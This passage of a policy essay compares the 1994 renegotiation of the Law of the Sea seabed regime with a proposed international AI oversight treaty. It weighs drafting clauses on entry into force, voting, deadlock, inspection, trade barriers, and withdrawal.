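- A standards body would write safety rules and certify countries whose own regulators enforce them. Trager and colleagues propose that members put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate.
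- An inspection agency would check compliance directly, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Altman, the head of OpenAI, and co-authors proposed one for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could require audits and restrict deployment.
- A joint project would have states develop or buy advanced AI together. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread the benefits. Miotti's more ambitious proposal would run the world's only facility for the most advanced AI.
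- A licensing agency would limit training, the computing-heavy process that produces a model. The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency to approve every training run above a certain size.

Some proposals, such as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would halt work towards superintelligence altogether. Its notes advise against taking smaller steps first because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Others combine several measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty and an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies.

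The IAEA is the most popular model and the most criticized. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the common objections: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and states do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. It suggests that several overlapping institutions may emerge instead. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) also predicts a network of institutions, although Microsoft, as a developer, has an interest in how strict they are. If several institutions do emerge, states that dislike strict rules could turn to the most lenient one, which would weaken a safeguard without anyone amending it.

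Few writers on AI have looked to the law of the sea. *International AI Institutions* reports that Nemitz proposed the institutions created under the Convention as a model for AI, including an international court to enforce the treaty. The review does not discuss the Seabed Authority. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the Convention among its precedents, but under aviation and shipping, where it draws lessons about common standards and continuous oversight. Neither source mentions the 1994 changes to the mining rules.

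*A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) notes that industrial states objected mainly to the seabed mining section of the Convention, and therefore assumes that no successful arrangement for Mars can require equitable sharing. This assumption goes too far, because the 1994 Agreement kept the general duty to share benefits.

### Seven points of comparison

The table compares the seabed with AI on the points most likely to affect whether states weaken a treaty's safeguards.

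| Point | Seabed, around 1994 | AI, late 2026 | Risk of weakening for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| States able to go it alone | Thirteen had invested, and none was mining | The United States and China lead | Higher |
| Whether the activity pays | Not yet | Already in wide use, with heavy investment | Higher |
| Speed of change | Slow | Fast | Higher for fixed rules |
| Harm across borders | Mainly lost export earnings | Attacks and accidents could reach any country | Lower |
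| Checking compliance | A mine is hard to hide | Data centres are visible, but copies of a model are not | Higher |
| Dependence on companies for information | High | High, with less to offer in return | Higher |
| Purpose of the safeguards | The contested ones mainly shared gains | Most oversight proposals aim to prevent harm | Lower, unless the rules are costly |

The 1994 Agreement did not depend on any single mining state, and it took effect without the United States. An AI treaty could hardly work without both the United States and China. If either stayed out, the treaty would not cover many of the leading companies, and the other country's companies would be at a disadvantage. Each country would therefore probably refuse to join without the other, and each could set conditions for joining.

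Staying outside a treaty is also easier in AI than in seabed mining. A mining company needs other countries to recognise its exclusive right to a site, and this need was the main weakness of the rival licensing arrangement of 1984. An AI company does not need such recognition, but it does need advanced chips. A few countries control critical steps in making those chips, so a state outside the treaty would not be completely free to ignore it.

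A state can also join a treaty and still cooperate with a holdout. In 2026, Japan signed a memorandum with the United States on developing deep-sea minerals in the same week that Japanese delegates reaffirmed their commitment to the Seabed Authority's process, according to Just Security. Members of an AI treaty could make similar arrangements with a large holdout that offered them better technology.

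A treaty comes under more pressure when the industry it governs is commercially successful. AI companies have far more to lose than the seabed mining consortia had by 1990, and Magliveras puts investment in the AI industry at many hundreds of billions of dollars. AI companies also take part in the debate about rules. For example, Microsoft held a workshop on international institutions in 2023, and one of its executives sat on the UN's advisory body on AI in a personal capacity. Companies would be involved from the start, though not necessarily as opponents, since some of their leaders have proposed international inspection.

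AI also changes much faster than seabed mining. The Convention took almost twelve years from signing to enter into force. A treaty signed in 2014 on a similar timeline would have entered into force in 2026, with a text written eight years before ChatGPT's release. The UN panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took four decades to obtain the stronger inspection powers of the Additional Protocol.

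Drafters could respond by letting an AI body update its rules quickly, but the body could use the same power to loosen them. Rapid change could also favour stricter rules. The discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme led to tougher IAEA safeguards, and a serious AI accident might have a similar effect.

States have a better reason to keep AI safeguards if the harm could reach them. Seabed mining threatened mainly the marine environment and the incomes of countries that mined the same metals on land, so the industrial states had little to fear. But AI can harm the countries that build it. Microsoft gives the example of a system developed in one country that someone in a second uses to attack a third. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

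A shared danger is not enough to make countries join an agreement, because each is tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint, as Barrett found with most environmental treaties. Countries also have to believe the danger is real. Roytburg describes an American president who rejected guardrails while officials discussed them, which suggests that even members of one government can disagree about the danger.

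Compliance is a problem for both regimes, but for different reasons. A seabed mine would be hard to conceal, because it needs ships and equipment at sea for long periods and has to land its ore. The difficulty is responding to violations, because the Seabed Authority has neither the budget nor the capacity to enforce its rules, according to an opinion piece for the Truman Project. With AI, inspectors could detect large data centres, and some researchers propose building monitoring into the chips. But a trained model is a file that people can copy, so it is much harder to know who has it and how they use it.

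Critics of the inspection model point out that inspectors cannot track AI as they track nuclear material. Others think states would refuse such intrusive oversight even if it worked. States that cannot check whether a rival is complying have good reason to ask for loose rules or an easy exit.

An AI body would depend on companies for information, as the Seabed Authority does, but the Authority has more to offer in return. Mining companies need a contract from the Authority if they want rights that most countries recognise, and the contract requires them to report their data. AI companies would need nothing from an oversight body unless its members made access to their markets or chips conditional on its approval. An AI body could also come to depend on companies for money. WAICO's agreement, for example, allows the organisation to accept corporate contributions if its Council approves and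 the money does not distort its purposes.

### Sharing gains and preventing harm

The seabed's environmental safeguards survived in 1994, but they did not yet cost the industrial states anything. Their survival is therefore only limited reassurance that an AI inspection agency or a limit on training would last.

Protective rules for AI would burden companies immediately. If leading companies released a new model every six months, a mandatory three-month safety test before release could put them half a cycle behind any competitor outside the treaty. A limit on training would be a greater burden, since it would prevent companies from building their next product. If states attack the rules that burden them most, as they did in 1994, the protective rules would be the most likely target in an AI treaty.

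Distributive clauses might be safer in an AI treaty than they were on the seabed. Ho and colleagues argue that sharing the benefits of advanced AI would give states a reason to join. Stafford and Trager propose an exchange in which the leading country shares technology and the countries behind it stop racing to catch up. In 1982 the developing countries had no mining programmes to give up in return for the industrial states' technology. Countries with their own AI programmes could offer restraint, which the leader might consider worth sharing its technology for.

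Many countries have no such programme, however, and would be in much the same position as the developing countries were in 1994. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that discussions of AI focus more on obtaining benefits and reducing risks than on who will receive the benefits and bear the risks. States might therefore reduce or leave out these countries' share without much public resistance.

### The case against the comparison

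Critics of the analogy could point out that nobody was mining the deep seabed in 1994, whereas AI is already in wide use, so an AI treaty would apply to existing companies from its first day. They could add that its safeguards would protect people who could see the danger, and that removing them would be much more visible than deleting a formula for nickel output.

The disputed rules were also unusual in requiring states to help finance a competitor to their own companies, and none of the four kinds of AI oversight body needs such a clause. Inspection treaties would be a closer precedent, and both the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation gained powers over time, whereas the seabed authority lost some of its powers.

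Another difference is that the states outside the seabed treaty were mostly allies, whereas the United States and China are rivals in AI. If both joined an AI treaty, each would want to keep the limits on the other, so they would agree to loosen the rules for everyone only if both thought mutual freedom was better than mutual restraint.

These are good reasons to expect an AI treaty to have a different history from Part XI, but they are weaker grounds for judging whether the treaty would be stronger. A visible industry has more employees, investors and customers who would object to strict rules, and the IAEA's stronger powers still depend on each state's consent.

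### The case for the comparison

The analogy is strongest on the question of which states have to join. The Convention reached its sixtieth ratification without the main industrial states, and an AI treaty could just as easily reach its required number without the states that host the leading companies. WAICO needs only three, so it could begin work soon and still have no influence over American companies.

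Theories of holdout power fit this situation well, because a state that the treaty needs can refuse to join unless its terms are met. The United States already objects in principle. TNW reports that at the UN dialogue in July 2026 it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its low-cost, open-source models as a public good. American objections to Part XI in 1982 were also partly about free markets and precedent, and they outlasted the mining industry's interest in the seabed.

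Supporters of an AI treaty would lack a bargaining advantage that the Convention provided. The industrial states wanted secure rules on navigation, fishing and coastal zones, which were part of the same package as Part XI, so the developing countries could offer these rules in return for ratification. Supporters of a treaty that dealt only with AI would have nothing similar to offer and would have to rely on access to markets, chips or technology, or on the holdouts' fear of an unrestrained rival.

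American ratification would also be uncertain even if negotiations succeeded, as it has been for the seabed agreement since 1994. According to *International AI Institutions*, American policy has since moved towards non-binding agreements. Such agreements do not need Senate approval, but a later president can abandon them.

### The verdict on premise 5

The seabed case applies to how states would bargain over an AI treaty, but it gives much less guidance on which safeguards they would attack. As in 1994, a few states could refuse to join and demand weaker terms. They would have more power than the 1994 holdouts because an AI treaty would need both the United States and China. The seabed case suggests that they would object to whatever burdens them most, which in AI would probably be limits on training and release.

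The timing would probably differ too. In 1982 a large majority adopted Part XI over American objections, so states that wanted changes had to seek them afterwards. AI negotiators know that history and may avoid a vote that the leading states would lose. They would then make concessions before signature, and the treaty's safeguards would be weak from the start. This would not be a reversal in the sense used here, because states would not have removed anything from an agreed text, but people who had hoped for stronger protection would be no better off.

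## Clauses for an international AI oversight body

If the states that host the leading AI companies bargain as the industrial states did before 1994, drafters need to know which clauses would survive that bargaining. Each of the ten clauses in the table addresses a weakness in the seabed regime or in one of the treaties compared with it. The clauses assume a body that limits how much computation developers may use to train a model and requires them to get its approval for large training runs.

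| Clause | What it would provide | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | The treaty takes effect only after every listed host state and 20 others have ratified it | The Convention reached sixty ratifications without the main industrial states |
| Locked core | A few articles can change only if all host states and three quarters of the others agree; technical limits go in an annex | The Convention's strongest clause protected a principle and left the working rules exposed |
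| Loosening | Raising a limit takes more votes than lowering it | A recommended seabed mine needs no votes in the Council, but refusing it takes two thirds |
| Deadlock | If members cannot decide or miss a deadline, the activity stays forbidden | The two-year rule on mining regulations favours the applicant |
| Separate votes | Host states and other members vote as two groups, and a change needs both | Under the 1982 text, the mining states feared that the others would outvote them |
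| Funding and posts | Last year's budget continues until members agree on a new one, and officials stay until someone replaces them | One government stopped the WTO's appeal court by refusing to appoint judges |
| Inspection | The body employs its own inspectors, collects its own data and bars staff from having interests in AI companies | The Seabed Authority depends on what contractors report |
| Members' benefits | Members trade advanced chips and AI services only with one another and with approved outsiders | Industrial states lost little by staying outside the Convention |
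| Parallel regimes | No member or signatory may join or recognise a laxer licensing system | Eight industrial states made their own arrangement for mine sites in 1984 |
| Exit | Leaving takes a year's notice, and inspections continue afterwards | A state can usually leave a treaty more easily than it can amend it |

One way to test a clause is to imagine a standoff like the one that led to the 1994 Agreement, in which most states have signed the treaty and the host states announce that they will stay out until the terms change. Most clauses have no legal force at that stage, so the test is whether a clause changes what either side loses by waiting. A clause that fails this test can still help later, if a host state has joined and wants to weaken the rules from inside.

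### Starting only with the host states

An AI treaty that took effect without the host states would restrain almost nobody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore makes those two countries the first members of the treaty's governing council.

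If every host state must ratify the treaty, any one of them can keep it from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

If the seabed history repeated itself with AI, this clause would help the host states. They would lose nothing by waiting, while the other states would have no regime to fall back on. The other states would still make concessions, probably sooner than they did over the seabed. The clause would only prevent a treaty from operating for years without the states it is supposed to restrain.

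Drafters could list only the United States and China, so that fewer states have a veto. Or they could name no states and require ratification by states that together have, say, 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But if one country had 75 per cent, the treaty could reach that threshold without the country with the second-largest share.

Trager, Harack and colleagues suggest in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that a small group of countries might start first and admit others later. They think this may be the only way to get an agreement soon, and that it could make a broad agreement easier by showing that the group can go ahead alone. In the replay, this would give the non-host states a fallback, but only if the group included countries with something the hosts need, such as chipmaking equipment.

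### A short locked core

An AI treaty that protected only a principle, such as "AI must remain safe", would have the same gap as Article 311(6) of the Convention, which protected only the common heritage principle. The treaty's protected core should list the operative provisions: the duty to seek approval, the right to inspect, the voting rules and the terms of exit.

The numbers belong outside it. Scientists measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research group, would require approval only above 10^27, a limit a thousand times higher. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more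 cheaply than people.)

A fixed limit on training computation also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model trained within the limit after five years would match one that had needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Trager and colleagues expect members to adjust the limit as methods improve. The draft by Scher and colleagues also bans research into more efficient training. The ban would slow the weakening of the limit but require states to accept much more.

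Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* recommends a brief founding charter covering transparency, non-malicious use and minimum standards for the most dangerous systems. Regions or industries could then add stricter agreements.

Mistakes in a locked core are hard to fix. Locking the core can also make the agreement seem more secure than it is, because members could raise the limit in the annex a thousandfold without amending a locked article. The annex therefore needs its own protection against loosening.

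Locking the core text against amendment would not have changed the outcome in the seabed case, since states can rewrite a treaty that is not yet in force. A short core would still give host states fewer details to object to. The 1982 Convention set fees in dollars and a formula limiting nickel production, and both were later listed among the difficulties with the treaty. An annex would let negotiators settle such figures without reopening the treaty.

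### Who can loosen a rule and who can tighten it

*International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions for any new AI body. Whether the body uses the same rule to approve and to reject a proposal matters just as much.

Suppose the body has 40 members, five of them host states. In one design, all members vote together and any change to a limit needs two thirds of the votes. In the other, loosening a limit needs two thirds of the hosts and two thirds of the other 35 members, while tightening one needs a simple majority of all members, including a majority of the hosts. The table assumes that every member votes.

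| | One vote, two thirds for any change | Separate votes, harder to loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to loosen | 27, from any members | 28: four hosts and 24 others |
| Others that five united hosts need in order to loosen | 22 | 24 |
| Members who can stop loosening | 14 | Two hosts, or 12 others |
| Votes needed to tighten | 27, from any members | 21, including three hosts |
| Whether the others can tighten without any host | Yes, with 27 of the 35 | No |
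| Members who can stop tightening | 14 | Three hosts, or any 20 members |

In a single vote, 27 states could impose a stricter limit on companies that none of them hosts. The host states would probably refuse to join on those terms, for the same reason the United States objected in 1982 to an assembly with one vote per nation.

Separate votes remove that objection. They raise the number of allies that united hosts need to loosen a rule only from 22 to 24, though drafters could raise it to 27 by requiring three quarters of the non-hosts. Separate votes help more when the hosts disagree, because any two of them can keep a limit in place. If the United States wanted to loosen a rule and China did not, China would need only one other host to stop it.

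The drawback is that three hosts can block every attempt to tighten the limit. A fixed limit becomes looser as training methods improve, so those three could weaken the rule just by refusing to change it. Drafters could address this with a schedule that lowers the limit automatically unless members stop it with the vote required for loosening. If a limit of 10^24 operations fell to a third of its value each year, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years. By then it might cover ordinary products, especially if progress in training methods had slowed.

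In the replay, the hosts would have little reason to oppose the separate votes, which protect them. They would oppose the automatic cuts and the requirement for 24 votes from the non-host states. The non-host states could offer to give up the cuts in exchange for keeping the voting threshold.

The existing drafts give the non-hosts less power. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a two-member council acts by consensus and can amend the treaty for every party, while the other parties can only recommend changes. Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure. This works while the two governments distrust each other, but if both wanted looser rules, no other country could stop them.

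The draft also allows the head of its technical body to change limits at once in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so one of the two governments can restore the looser rule by doing nothing. An emergency tightening would be safer if it stayed in force until the council voted to remove it.

The treaty sketched by Forethought allocates votes by investment and gives the United States 52 per cent of them. Amendments need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment but not pass one alone. Changes to the limit on training are not listed as major decisions, though, so they need only a simple majority. On that wording, the United States could raise the limit without any other member's consent.

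### Conditions for loosening

Drafters can also require proof that a rule is no longer needed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

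Scher and colleagues suggest that limits on AI might end after researchers have succeeded for years in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and after controls on misuse have proved strong. These are sensible aims, but governments could argue at length about whether anyone had met them. Finke describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, in which the conditions that best track the danger are the hardest to check.

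An absence of AI accidents would be easier to check. But it would be weak evidence that larger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the evidence, but governments might not accept its verdict, and companies would have a strong interest in influencing the council.

In the replay, hosts could join now and argue about the conditions later, which makes this clause easier to accept than a permanent limit. But it also postpones the dispute until they are members, with all their power to block decisions.

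### Refusal as the result of deadlock

An AI treaty could reverse the Seabed Authority's two-year rule and treat silence, a tied vote or a missed deadline as a refusal.

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this. A training run between the two limits may not begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and either side may refuse. Training runs below the lower limit need no approval.

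The obvious drawback is delay. A body with too few staff would in effect ban projects by failing to review them in time. A government could also refuse a rival's projects out of spite. If American inspectors turned down every Chinese run, Chinese inspectors would soon turn down American ones. Requiring written reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals to a technical panel would help, provided that the run stayed forbidden during the appeal.

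This clause would do badly in the replay. Mining states in 1994 wanted near-certain approval for qualified companies, and AI hosts would want the same. The best hope for the clause is the hosts' rivalry, since each might accept the risk of refusal in return for a say over the other's largest projects. A compromise would be to keep automatic refusal for runs near the upper limit and approve smaller ones automatically after a fixed period.

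Finke proposes an initial treaty of five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. But a treaty with a fixed term presumably lapses if they cannot agree on an extension either, so a government that wanted to end the limits could do so by refusing to agree to either. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last year preparing larger projects. Drafters could prevent this by keeping the limits in force until the parties adopted the conditions.

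### Money and appointments

An oversight body with strong powers can still fail if nobody funds it or fills its posts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council appoints the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and adopts the budget, to which only council members contribute. Both decisions need consensus, so one refusal could leave the post empty or the budget unapproved. The WTO's appeal court stopped working because one member blocked appointments to it.

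If budgets rolled over and officials stayed in office until replaced, refusing to approve a budget or appointment would no longer stop the work. A government might then object that it was paying for an organisation it no longer trusted, under a director it could not remove. Drafters could allow the director to be removed by a vote of both groups, while ensuring that disagreement alone never left the post vacant.

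No clause can force a large state to pay. But if members funded a reserve worth two years' spending before the treaty took effect, the body would have time to find other money.

The replay shows how much this clause depends on the one about entry into force. If the host states stayed out of a treaty already in force, a contribution scale based on their wealth would raise almost nothing, as the Authority's would have. If the treaty could not take effect without them, paying their share of the reserve would be one condition of joining.

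### Inspectors, data and conflicts of interest

Scher and colleagues propose inspections at suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year in each country. But each visit needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better default, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it.

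The other checks in the draft partly make up for this. The United States and China would each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Contracts that stop employees from reporting violations would be void, and parties would offer asylum to whistle-blowers and their families.

Inspection could also expose trade secrets. Trager and colleagues note that states with weaker AI industries might use it to learn how the leaders' systems work. Under their certification plan, national regulators would oversee the companies. This would protect secrets, but it would rely on governments to police companies they may want to succeed, just as the seabed regime relies on sponsoring states.

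Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink a small pool of inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced work. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude most of the people who could recognise a violation. The waiting period between jobs and the public register of interests that U4 proposed for the Seabed Authority would exclude fewer of them. Bayer would let states veto the basic standards but not technical enforcement, and proposes rotating seats, public comment and rights of appeal to prevent any one group from taking over the body.

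If the 1994 negotiation were repeated for AI, the countries where AI companies are based would probably accept conflict-of-interest rules but contest access to their companies. The likely result is an international body that does something close to certifying national regulators. To keep certification from becoming a formality, the treaty would need to give international staff the right to accompany national inspectors and see the original data.

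### Benefits for members and limits on outsiders

Of the ten clauses, this one most changes what a holdout loses by waiting. Trager and colleagues propose trade barriers that would stop members from importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and from selling AI chips to those countries. Each member would have to write these rules into its own law to keep its certificate. Penalties would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an outsider would have to get the rules changed.

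*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", which would deny the most advanced chips to states that do not comply with the inspection system. Scher and colleagues go further and would allow only parties to own or run AI chips capable of dangerous work. Forethought would be more lenient, offering a share of the profits and the right to buy AI services to outsiders "in good standing", meaning those that do not train very large models without permission. This matters for poorer countries, which might stay out because they lack the staff to join.

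The drawbacks include lost trade and a world split into blocs. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key state left, others might drop their own penalties in turn until the strict version of the agreement collapsed.

The result of the replay depends on which country stays out. If the United States had joined and China had not, the clause would have real force. American controls on chip exports to China date from October 2022. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how, by the summer of 2026, the American government was also deciding who abroad could use some advanced models. The government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for one specialised model.

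The United States already controls much of what the clause could withhold from it if it stayed out. Its foreign suppliers still have some influence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the country depends on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, neither of which can be replaced at present. But the Dutch government would have to risk American retaliation on behalf of a treaty, and Forethought concedes that threats to withhold supplies now look unlikely. The clause would therefore put pressure on most countries, but probably not enough on the United States.

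### No parallel regimes

A ban on joining or recognising rival arrangements would bind members from the day the treaty took effect. To make a difference if the seabed history repeated itself, the ban would also have to bind states that had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it.

Five of the eight states in the 1984 Understanding had signed the Convention. A duty that began at signature would have made them choose between the two. This would have shown earlier which states were serious, but some might have chosen the Understanding and never signed the Convention.

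A ban on rivals is hard to keep once members can build their own. The satellite organisation INTELSAT tried one. Its interim agreement of 1964 committed members to a single global system and ruled out regional ones. The United States wanted to keep the rule in the permanent agreements, but these included a procedure for approving separate systems, as Forethought recounts. Competitors appeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

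The ban should cover only systems with looser limits than the treaty's. If it also covered stricter systems, a group of countries that adopted tighter limits would be breaking the treaty, and members would lose the chance to try out a rule before adopting it for everyone.

### Leaving the treaty

The drafts differ on how quickly a state may leave. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice and a statement that extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests, wording that arms control treaties also use. During that year the leaving state must hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or military action if it began to develop superintelligence.

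Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, because a country outside the treaty might suddenly build a large data centre and members would want to be free to respond in time. The fastest builders have needed about four months. About 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in one study required longer notice. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building the most advanced AI.

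The twelve-month notice period gives the remaining members time to react to a state that leaves in order to race ahead, and the four-month period lets members react to a state that never joined. A treaty that included all the host states would need the shorter period less.

A long list of exit duties discourages states from joining, and some of the duties may be unenforceable, since a nuclear-armed power is unlikely to hand over its chips just because a treaty requires it. Scher and colleagues therefore mention physical measures, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Forethought would give such switches to the leaders of all founding members. The switches would make leaving risky from the first day, but an attacker who gained control of them could disable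 a country's AI systems.

In the replay, exit terms matter to states already outside only if they give those states a reason to stay out. The hosts would ask for an easy exit, as the United States did over Antarctic mining. Drafters might agree to a shorter notice period but require a departing state to keep accepting inspections for several years, so that the other members could see whether it was breaking the old limits.

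### Objections to locking the terms

Members can change the limits in the annex without amending the treaty, and emergency powers can work within a day. This answers much of the objection critics could raise that AI rules have to change too fast for these procedures. Limits sometimes need to be loosened quickly too, for instance when one blocks a harmless medical system. Scher and colleagues let the technical body exempt particular activities, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless a council member vetoes the exemption. Exempting a named use is safer than raising the limit for everyone, because a higher limit would also allow the worrying projects that prompted it.

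The complaint that locked terms keep states away is harder to answer. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects, and thinks a state with too little freedom under the treaty would be more likely to break it. One solution is to start with interim terms, as INTELSAT did. Its interim terms gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes, with a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. According to Forethought, this let the founders set up the organisation within two years of the American law that proposed it, and the permanent terms of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

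That worked for the weaker members because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country with a growing lead in AI would enter a planned renegotiation stronger than before. Forethought proposes replacing its interim treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 at the latest. By then, the leading country might hardly need the others. If the treaty includes such a date, the interim terms should at least stay in force until members agree on new ones.

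The last objection is that a later change may be a justified correction. The 1994 Agreement removed a production ceiling and a funding duty written for an industry that did not exist, and some of those changes were sensible. Requiring separate votes by industrial and developing states would have allowed them, since both groups accepted the text and no state voted against it. It would also have allowed the losses that Iran and Cuba regretted, because a reluctant vote counts the same as a willing one.

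Drafters could make it easier to tell a needed correction from a concession to pressure by requiring an independent panel to publish its assessment six months before any vote to loosen a limit. A government could still give way to pressure, but it would have to vote against published evidence. The wait would also delay corrections that everyone agreed were needed.
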